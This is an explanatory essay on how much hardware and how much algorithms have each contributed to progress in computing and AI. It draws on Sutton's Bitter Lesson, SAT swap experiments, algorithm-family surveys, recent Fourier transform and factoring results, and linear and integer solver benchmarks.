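# Computing power or better algorithms: what has driven progress in computing and AI

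## How hardware gains and algorithmic gains are measured

Computers solve most problems far faster than they did a few decades ago because engineers have built machines that carry out more operations per second, and programmers and mathematicians have found methods that need fewer operations. Computer scientists have long asked how much each contributed. The answer now matters financially in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers buy huge amounts of hardware because they expect more of it to give them better systems.

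An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a machine to follow. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses, or a machine's capacity to perform them. AI researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), a high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year performs about 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest AI training run as of January 2025 had used about 45,000 times that.

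Hardware progress is usually described by Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He later slowed this to every two years, or a 32-fold gain in a decade. People now also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation. But the compute that goes into AI has grown much faster than chips have improved. According to Our World in Data, it has doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing speed per dollar has doubled only about every two and a half years. The difference is mostly due to developers spending more to buy more chips and run them for longer. Hardware progress here therefore means both better machines and more of them. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with fewer operations, or a better result with the same number.

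### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is the short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. In his account, the available compute looks fixed over the length of one research project, so researchers improve their systems by building in what they know about the subject. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and someone with a simpler method and far more compute overtakes them.

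Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much compute they get.

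Search and learning, the methods Sutton's essay favours, are themselves algorithms, so the essay can't quite mean that hardware matters and ideas don't, though people often cite it that way. The French AI safety centre CeSIA, in *Scaling*, reads Sutton as objecting only to engineering that encodes human knowledge of one domain, and not to general inventions such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

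The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that human ingenuity is as important as before but is now applied in different places. Networks that label images work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and training would be many times more expensive if a network had to learn this from scratch. People also choose the network's structure, assemble the training examples and write the labels. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, and that a fair comparison should count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human effort.

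The point about Moore's law has mattered less than he expected, at least for the largest developers, who made up for slower improvement in chips by buying more of them. The point about human effort has held up better, and it makes hardware and algorithmic gains harder to measure.

Sutton has mixed feelings about language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, and said the field does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. The two men therefore agree more than the titles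 of their essays suggest. Both think algorithms matter, and Sutton claims that the ones that matter are those that gain most from extra compute.

### Three ways to divide the credit

In 2013 Katja Grace made an early attempt to measure both kinds of gain, in a survey of six fields that included chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. According to the summary in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, by the research group AI Impacts, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts has low confidence in that range, and notes that one of the optimisation problems in the survey had attracted attention because its software had improved so much. Choosing famous cases can therefore overstate the typical gain from algorithms.

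The simplest way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms is to compare the logarithms of their speedups. In an invented example, a calculation runs 100,000 times faster than it did thirty years ago because new machines are 100 times faster and a new algorithm needs only a thousandth of the operations. The two speedups multiply (100 × 1,000 = 100,000), so their logarithms add. In base 10, the logarithm is 2 for hardware, 3 for the algorithm and 5 for the total, which gives hardware a log share of 2/5, or 40%, and algorithms 3/5, or 60%. Counting doublings gives the same shares, with about 6.6 doublings from hardware and 10 from algorithms.

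Hardware's 40% log share is not a share of the speed itself. The calculation would lose 99% of its present speed without the new machines and 99.9% without the new algorithm. The method also assumes that the factors multiply, as in the much-quoted 43-million-fold speedup of optimisation software, but sometimes they don't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to language models one by one and then all together. The combined gain was little more than a third of the product of the separate gains.

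A swap experiment replaces the assumption with a test: run old software on new machines, and new software on old machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver has to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. They gave each solver 200 test problems, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. These are the numbers of problems that the best solver of each generation solved:

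| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver (1996–2003) | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver (2016–2019) | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old machine solved 106 problems, while old software on the new machine solved 93, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. However, hardware's percentage share of the gain depends on the order of the upgrades. The new machine added 20 solved problems with the old software and 89 with the new software. Both upgrades together added 122, so hardware accounts for 16% of the gain if one upgrades the machine first and 73% if one upgrades the software first.

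The pattern is clearer in individual solvers. On the 1999 machine, Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 of 200 problems, and MapleSat, from 2019, solved 77. On the 2019 machine, Grasp solved 76 and MapleSat 195. These counts don't measure speedups, but the limit of 200 problems could only have narrowed the gap between the solvers. One likely reason for the gap is that programmers write for the machines they have. Fichte and colleagues note that programmers exploit new hardware features and that chip designers respond to the needs of current algorithms.

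Swap experiments need old software that still runs, and much of it has disappeared. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical records instead. They used regression, a statistical method that fits a line through data, to relate performance to the logarithm of compute in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Compute accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. At the oil company BP, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells, after adjusting for the easy sites running out. The residual, which is the variation that compute does not account for, includes the effect of better algorithms along with everything else.

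The weakness of this method is that compute and algorithms tend to improve in the same years. If both factors in the invented calculation grew at a steady rate for the whole thirty years, a plot of the logarithm of speed against the logarithm of hardware power would be a perfect straight line. An analyst might then give hardware 100% of the credit, although its log share is 40%. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, since they credit gains in weather forecasting to compute together with the algorithms needed to harness it.

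Two other arguments support the view that more computing power causes better results. Forecasters at the US weather agency test whether a longer calculation improves the forecast before they get a bigger computer, and owners are unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. These are good arguments, but they don't establish how much of the improvement is due to computing power.

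### When the gain depends on scale

The trouble with the SAT table can arise whenever an algorithm's advantage depends on the size of the problem. If an old method needs n² operations for a problem of size n and a new one needs 100n, then at n = 1,000 the old method takes a million operations and the new one 100,000, a gain of 10. At n = 1,000,000 the gain is 10,000. Below n = 100 the new method is slower. So the algorithm's contribution can't be given as a single number, and the sizes people attempt depend on the machines they own.

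Now suppose both methods run on a better machine, which can perform 10¹² operations where the old one could perform 10⁶. The largest solvable problem grows from size 1,000, with the old method on the old machine, to 10 billion, with the new method on the new machine, a factor of 10 million. Hardware's share of that gain depends on which upgrade is counted first, and either order gives a correct calculation. If the machine is upgraded first, hardware contributes a factor of 1,000, or 43% of the gain on a log scale. If the method is upgraded first, hardware contributes a factor of 1,000,000, or 86%.

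AI researchers handle this with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C). In the example above, C is n² and the new method needs 100√C, so f(C) = √C/100. The gain is 10 when the old method uses a million operations and 10,000 when it uses 10¹², as before.

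An improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) has the same value at every C, and scale-dependent if the value changes with C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the difference with graphs of capability against compute, where a scale-invariant improvement shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

There is a compact formula for the case that matters most in AI, where a model's error falls as a power of its training compute. Let the part of the error that training can remove be aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

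f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every value of C. If β is larger, the gain grows with C for as long as the formula holds. Gundlach and colleagues found a growing gain when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The gain was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one.

Sutton's thesis can be tested in these terms. If it is right, the methods that win in the long run should be those whose f(C) rises with C.

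A rising f(C) also distorts measurements of progress over time. Suppose the hypothetical new method appears in some year, nobody has another idea afterwards, and budgets grow a hundredfold per decade. Since f(C) = √C/100, the gain over the old method still grows tenfold per decade. A researcher who used the old method as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress throughout, while one who used the new method would report none. Gundlach and colleagues argue that estimates for language models have this problem, because the measured rate depends on which older model is used for comparison.

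### What the term "algorithmic progress" covers

Most studies of AI infer the contribution of algorithms. Researchers estimate compute, measure performance, and call whatever compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Gundlach and colleagues, for example, define "training algorithms" in a footnote as everything except compute.

The term "algorithmic progress" covers everything except compute, most importantly the training data. The researcher Beren Millidge objects to the term for this reason in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Epoch AI now prefers "software progress". Some experimental evidence supports the objection. In tests on small language models, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributed a larger gain to better data than to better models. Collecting and filtering text takes skill, but few computer scientists would call the result an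 algorithm, and it looks more like the relocated human work that Brooks described.

The remainder also includes gains from engineering, such as careful tuning of a model's settings, but it misses some of them. FlashAttention, a program that reorganises how a Transformer uses memory, shortens training without changing the number of operations. The same chips then perform more FLOP in a day, so anyone who counts FLOP will treat the improvement as extra compute. Patel and Han suspect that the gains from much research on model design are also counted as compute, because that research mainly kept training from breaking down as models and clusters grew, which made it possible to use more compute.

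## Textbook algorithms, the Fourier transform and integer factoring

Algorithmic progress is easiest to measure on textbook computer science problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. These problems have exact answers, so a mathematician can count the operations a published algorithm needs. That count measures the algorithm's contribution directly, with no need to estimate it by subtracting the effect of hardware from total progress.

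### The Sherry and Thompson survey

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its evidence was a single example, software for linear optimisation. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined whether that example was typical.

They chose 57 textbooks from eleven fields, roughly one per field for each decade since the 1960s, and listed the problems the textbook writers had thought important enough to discuss. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. They then searched more than 1,100 research papers to find when each algorithm was discovered and how many operations it took. They kept only exact methods, which always find the right answer.

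A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case time complexity, which is the rate at which the number of operations grows with the size of the input, n, for the hardest inputs. Complexity ignores fixed multipliers and smaller terms, so computer scientists write 0.5(n² + n) operations as O(n²). Spreading the same work over several processors, running it on a graphics chip or saving only memory did not count as an improvement.

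A good example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes about n³ operations, and he soon found another that takes n². Within two years Michael Shamos had a method that takes n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found one that takes n. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of operations by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20, or a trillion in total. No method can have a lower complexity than Kadane's, because any method has to read the whole list.

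Sherry and Thompson turned each family's total gain into an average yearly rate and compared it with SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor speed, over the years 1978 to 2017. An early draft of the paper, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, which works out at about 32% a year. These are the results for the 110 families that they could compare:

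| Problem size n | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

Families varied widely around these medians. Just under half barely improved, even on large problems. Some of them already had the best possible algorithm, and others may have attracted little research. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because an algorithm that took polynomial time, such as n² or n³, replaced one that took exponential time. In exponential time, each small addition to the input multiplies the work.

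Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. Each extra dial with ten digits makes the job ten times longer. A computer 50,000 times faster can therefore handle fewer than five extra dials in the same time, so four decades of better processors would hardly help with a lock of 50 dials. A polynomial algorithm can make such a problem easy. One such family of problems involves finding the best arrangement of a search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes n³ operations, and Hu and Tucker found one that takes n log n.

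The shares in the table rise with n because most of these improvements give larger gains on larger problems. Nearest-neighbour search, for example, finds the item in a collection that is closest to a given one. The simple method compares the given item with all n others, while the best one needs only about log n steps. At n = 100, the base-2 logarithm is 6.6, so the gain is 100/6.6, or about 15 times. At n = 100 million, the logarithm is only 26.6, so the gain is about 4 million times.

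Algorithms and hardware both contributed to the rise from 18% to 43%, since people can only work on a billion items if they have machines that can store and process them.

The comparison with hardware is also rough. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would have used on a large problem, so measuring from there overstates the later improvement. But Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, which account for much of the practical progress because many users are happy with an answer close to the best. SPECInt measures processors, so it leaves out the gains from buying more of them. The finding that progress was uneven across families is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

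### Rare jumps

Hardware improved fairly smoothly over this period, but algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps. Sherry and Thompson counted 276 algorithms that either founded a family or lowered its complexity. Of these, 113 were founders and 163 were improvements, an average of 1.44 improvements per family over as much as eighty years. They estimated that a problem with an n² algorithm had about a 0.5% chance each year of getting one that takes n operations.

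An average yearly rate hides these jumps. Suppose a family gains a factor of a million in one year and nothing in the next forty. Its average improvement is about 41% a year, which looks better than hardware's. But anyone who needed a faster program during those forty years would have had to buy a faster computer. The split between hardware and algorithms in a single family therefore depends heavily on which dates a researcher compares.

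The jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s researchers started 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, the easier discoveries may have run out, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

### Constant factors and algorithms that nobody can run

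Because the survey ignores fixed multipliers, it would overstate progress if new algorithms generally had larger multipliers than the ones they replaced.

Sherry and Thompson tested this by reconstructing the number of steps, including multipliers, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains were nearly the same as before, so the simplification seems harmless for most textbook problems. They concede that the check may miss the algorithms for which the simplification is most misleading, because the steps of very complicated algorithms are hard to count.

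Sherry and Thompson give the example of matrix multiplication, the operation on tables of numbers that takes up most of the computation in modern AI. The school method takes about N³ operations to multiply two N-by-N tables. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd published a method that takes about N^2.376. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it or its successors, because their constant factors are too large.

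AI systems have now found more such algorithms. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by one of its models, that multiplies matrices in about N^(9/4) operations, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the new exponent implies 178 times fewer operations than the school method (N³ divided by N^(9/4) is N^(3/4)). A survey based only on complexity would include that whole gain, although it has made no program in use faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent AI-found algorithms are "galactic", the field's term for algorithms that are faster only on problems too large to arise in practice.

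To avoid a related error, Sherry and Thompson recorded no gain when a family moved from one exponential algorithm to a better exponential one, because large problems remained impossible to solve. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an example from the October release, a new method for the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) operations, compared with 2^(0.5n) for the classic method. For a thousand numbers, it needs about a thousandth as many operations, but that is still about 2^490.

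### The Fourier transform

Algorithms for computing the Fourier transform made one of the most useful advances of all, then improved very little for sixty years, until several more results appeared within two months. The discrete Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as the height of a sound wave at regular intervals, into n numbers that give the strength of each frequency in it. Audio compression, mobile phones and medical scanners depend on it.

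Calculating each of the n outputs directly from all n inputs takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes about n log n, though others had had equivalent ideas earlier. The FFT separates the inputs in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the two results with about n further operations. Each half can be split in the same way, giving log n rounds of halving, and each round takes about n operations in total.

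The fast Fourier transform reduces the computation roughly 100-fold for 1,024 points, according to IEEE's *What Is the FFT?*, and about 50,000-fold for a million points. The latter happens to equal the whole improvement in processors since 1978 by Sherry and Thompson's measure. Users of Cooley and Tukey's algorithm got this gain as soon as they had programmed it.

For the next six decades, researchers could only reduce the multiplier. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) cites a recent figure of 3.75 × n log n operations when n is a power of two. Many people suspected that n log n was the limit, though nobody had proved it without extra assumptions.

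On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for the Fourier transform that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) operations. It was part of a large set of results produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the set took as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Cook's *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026), ε is 10^(−13) and the algorithm has no practical value for now. For a million points, the FFT takes about 20 million operations, ignoring constant factors, and the new formula reduces this by less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation. Halving the work would require an n whose logarithm has three trillion digits.

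The same release contained a similar result for multiplying whole numbers, a closely related problem because the fastest known methods use Fourier transforms. The saving in the exponent was only 2^(−182), but David Harvey, who helped to find the previous best algorithm, called the improvement enormous. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he compares it with the improvements of 2007 and 2021, which changed the formula by factors that grow far more slowly than any power of log n, however small. He is right about the mathematics, but a measure by which this step is larger than the earlier ones clearly has little to do with the speed of a computer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who come to understand the ideas will find some.

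Cook had wondered whether the tiny gap would grow, and it soon did. Within weeks, online contributors, many of them building on each other's computer-checked proofs, raised the saving in the exponent from 10^(−13) to about 0.003. Yao and Liu increased it by 5.9 billionths, partly by raising one of the construction's internal parameters from 7,760 to 11,640. They note that this change also affects the hidden multipliers.

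Then on November 24 OpenAI proved a much stronger result, which lowered the exponent of the logarithm to about one half. The result counts the gates in a linear circuit, a standard model described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026). The circuit starts from the n inputs, and each gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. OpenAI proved that n(log n)^(1/2+ε) gates are enough for any ε above zero, and that every circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n). The proof checker Lean has verified both bounds.

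The saving comes from processing many signals together. OpenAI's proof starts with the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that is a product of many basic operations. When the inputs are suitably combined, a polynomial gives the correct result in almost every position. Its degree grows only with the square root of the number of basic operations. The circuit then corrects the few positions where the polynomial is wrong.

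For a million points, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the approximate counts before constants are as follows:

| Method | Operations for a million points | Gain over the FFT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1 trillion | 50,000 times slower |
| FFT (1965) | 20 million | 1 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 20 million | 1.0000000000003 |
| Online contributors, November 2026 | 19.8 million | about 1.01 |
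| OpenAI, November 24, 2026 | 4.5 million | 4.5 |

The new exponent can give at most a 4.5-fold gain at this size, and at most 6.3-fold even for a trillion points. The method may well be slower in practice. OpenAI gave no explicit multipliers for it, and the model leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory, which takes up most of the running time of real FFT programs.

The lower bound may be the more useful half of the result for forecasting progress. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on restrictions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 assumption that no weight in the circuit is larger than one. OpenAI's proof allows any weights. So the Fourier transform in this model, like the maximum subarray problem, has no large algorithmic improvement left. Any further big gains in speed must come from hardware, or from programs that make better use of it.

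### Integer factoring

Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard, and for decades people have tested how hard it is on a published list of challenge numbers. The factoring record is therefore a good measure of what hardware and algorithms can do together.

The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N, the number to factor. To factor 1,649, one can start from 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and the difference 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

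For a large N, the computer has to collect millions of remainders that factor entirely into small primes, then work out which of them multiply to give a square. Collecting them takes by far the longest, but the work is easy to divide among machines because each can search a different range independently. In 1994 about 600 volunteers used this method over the internet to factor RSA-129, a number with 129 decimal digits (426 bits).

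The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea of John Pollard's from 1988, does part of the search in number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. This makes the candidates much smaller, so more of them break up into small primes. The usual estimates of the two costs, leaving out terms that matter less and less as N grows, are

quadratic sieve: exp((ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2))

number field sieve: exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

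where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The important difference is that the power of ln N falls from a half to a third. In 1996 a team used the number field sieve to factor RSA-130, which is one digit longer than RSA-129, with only a fraction of the computer time. Every later record on the list has used the same method. The right-hand column shows how much work the formula implies, compared with the record of 2020:

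| Date | Number | Bits | Work (829 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | RSA-130 | 430 | 1/1,100,000 |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | 1/37,000 |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | 1/6 |
| 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | 1 |
| September 3, 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 |
| September 19, 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 | 6.7 |

The number field sieve's advantage over the quadratic sieve also grows with the size of the number being factored. Going from RSA-129, factored in 1994, to the 829-bit number factored in 2020 multiplies the work by about 280 million with the quadratic sieve, but by only 1.3 million with the number field sieve. The newer method's relative advantage is therefore more than 200 times larger at the size of the 2020 record. Reaching that record with the quadratic sieve would have required far more hardware.

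After that jump, progress came from faster hardware, more machines and refinements to the programs. The work behind the record grew about 1.1 million-fold between 1996 and 2020, doubling every 14 months. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, accounts for a factor of only about 4,000. The remaining factor of about 260 must have come from the other two. The team that set the 2020 record estimated that better algorithms and software had made a related calculation, a few months earlier, three times faster than previous records implied, after allowing for newer hardware.

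The 829-bit record took about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. It stood for more than six years before new records were set twice in 16 days. As PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

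The formula implies that factoring an 896-bit number is about seven times as hard as factoring an 829-bit one. It would have taken roughly 18,000 core-years with the software and processors of 2020. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. According to the formula, that is about 30 times harder than factoring an 896-bit number, so it would take many more GPUs or much more time.

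It is hard to say whether the new record is a gain from hardware or from algorithms. Under Sherry and Thompson's rules it involves no algorithmic progress, since moving the same work to a GPU doesn't count. Someone who counted operations would agree and attribute the whole sevenfold increase to compute. But data centres had been full of GPUs for years, and they were of little use for record factoring until somebody did the long, tedious work of rewriting the software. The rewritten program would have had no advantage on a machine without GPUs.

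This is probably best described as engineering, which the usual comparison between computing power and algorithms leaves out. That engineering took people less effort in September 2026 because coding agents did much of the work that had kept specialists from attempting it. The hardware already existed, and the mathematics dated from the 1990s.

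## Linear and integer optimisation software

Airlines use optimisation software to assign crews to flights, and oil companies use it to plan what their refineries produce. Most of these problems are linear programs or integer programs. Researchers have kept old versions of the software that solves them, called solvers, and can run old and new versions on the same computer. Optimisation therefore has some of the best measurements of algorithmic progress, as well as the most quoted one.

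### How solvers work

A linear program is a problem of finding the most profitable or cheapest plan when profits, costs and limits all rise in proportion to the quantities chosen. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a table and $400 on a cabinet. A table takes 6 hours of carpentry and 1 hour of painting, and a cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 hours. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting a week. With x tables and y cabinets, the problem is to

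maximise 500x + 400y, where 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and neither x nor y is negative.

The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earns $2,100. If the workshop can't leave a cabinet half finished, x and y must be whole numbers, and the problem becomes an integer program. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet earns $1,900, but 4 tables and no cabinets earns $2,000.

On a graph, the plans that the linear program allows form a four-sided region, and the best plan is at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (3, 1.5), where it stops because both neighbouring corners are worse. Interior-point methods, which became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the region. They need few steps, but each step requires solving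 a large system of equations.

Most solvers use branch and bound for integer programs. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and finds the plan with 1.5 cabinets. It then splits the problem into one part with at least 2 cabinets and another with at most 1. The best plan in the first part earns $1,800. The best plan in the second has 3⅓ tables, so the solver splits that part again, into plans with at most 3 tables, which earn up to $1,900, and plans with at least 4, which earn up to $2,000. Solving these five linear programs shows that $2,000 is the most the workshop can earn.

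A cutting plane is an extra limit that rules out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number plan. Adding an eighth of the carpentry limit to a quarter of the painting limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y has to be a whole number, it can be at most 4. With that limit added, the linear program's solution is 4 tables and no cabinets, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

### The 43-million-fold speedup

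*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, describes a production planning example that it credits to the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. The model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributed 39% of the speedup and algorithms 61%.

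Grötschel probably got the figures from Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind the solver CPLEX and later its rival Gurobi. Grötschel (2014), in *Future perspectives of optimization*, marked other linear programming speedups "Courtesy Bob Bixby". Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a test that matches the council's example, using a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

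The algorithmic factor was measured, but nobody measured the 82 years, which is almost exactly 29.8 days multiplied by the assumed hardware gain of 1,000. A typical computer of 1988 could hardly have loaded the model. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) note in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that the largest linear program Bixby's test computer could handle in 1999 had about 1.7 million variables.

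The planning model was also far from typical. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that between 1988 and 2004 the average speedup across a whole set of linear programs was 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. On these figures, algorithms account for 52% of the combined speedup on a log scale, and they sped up the planning model 13 times as much as the average problem. Even the average overstates the gain from algorithms, because Bixby timed three algorithms on each problem and counted only the fastest, a choice he concedes is debatable.

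Large models tended to gain the most. According to Koch and colleagues, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 constraints. Gains also varied over time. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reports no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, and then a roughly threefold gain for the simplex method on large models. In an example from 2004 to 2015, nearly all the speedup would have come from hardware. The typical family in the survey of 113 algorithm families improved far more slowly than linear programming.

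### Integer programs

The council also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain for integer programs between 1991 and 2008, a figure that also goes back to Bixby. In late 2007 he ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average gains to get a factor of over 29,000.

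The largest single gain, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998. By then, mathematicians had published thirty years of work on cutting planes and other techniques, but commercial solvers used almost none of it. The CPLEX programmers set out to add as much of it as they could. As with the factoring records of 2026, the speedup came from implementing existing methods.

The total of 29,000 is much less certain than the 43,000 for the planning model, because it is the product of eleven averages, each over a different selection of problems. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of only 68. That figure is probably far too low, because the 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit, against 67% for the 2007 version, and the tests did not measure how much longer the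 old version would have needed for the rest.

Bixby later extended his chain of comparisons to 2017 and got a software speedup of 1.3 million times. He also said that today's software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on today's machine. If one accepts the 1.3 million figure, this implies that hardware became roughly 4,300 times faster and accounts for 37% of the combined speedup on a log scale.

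### The solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues made a more careful comparison for the following two decades. For each problem they took the fastest solver from around 2001 and the fastest from 2020, since the best choice varied greatly from problem to problem. To isolate the hardware, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7, which was about 20 times faster on average. They then ran the old and new solvers on the i7. The log shares below follow from their averages:

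| | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Total | Log share of hardware | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 | 58% | 42% |
| Integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 43% | 57% |

Speedups on individual problems varied widely around the averages. One integer program ran 33 times faster with the new software on the i7 than with the old software on the Pentium III. Another ran 43,725 times faster, taking less than 3 seconds instead of 32 hours, because the old solver had examined 28,354 branches and the new one needed none.

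Most of the test problems came from public benchmark collections, including three editions of MIPLIB, the standard library of integer programs. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were solved too quickly to time accurately and integer programs that the new solvers couldn't solve within six hours. Of the 339 integer programs that remained, the old solvers could finish only 105 within a day, even on the i7. The factor of 50 is an average over those 105.

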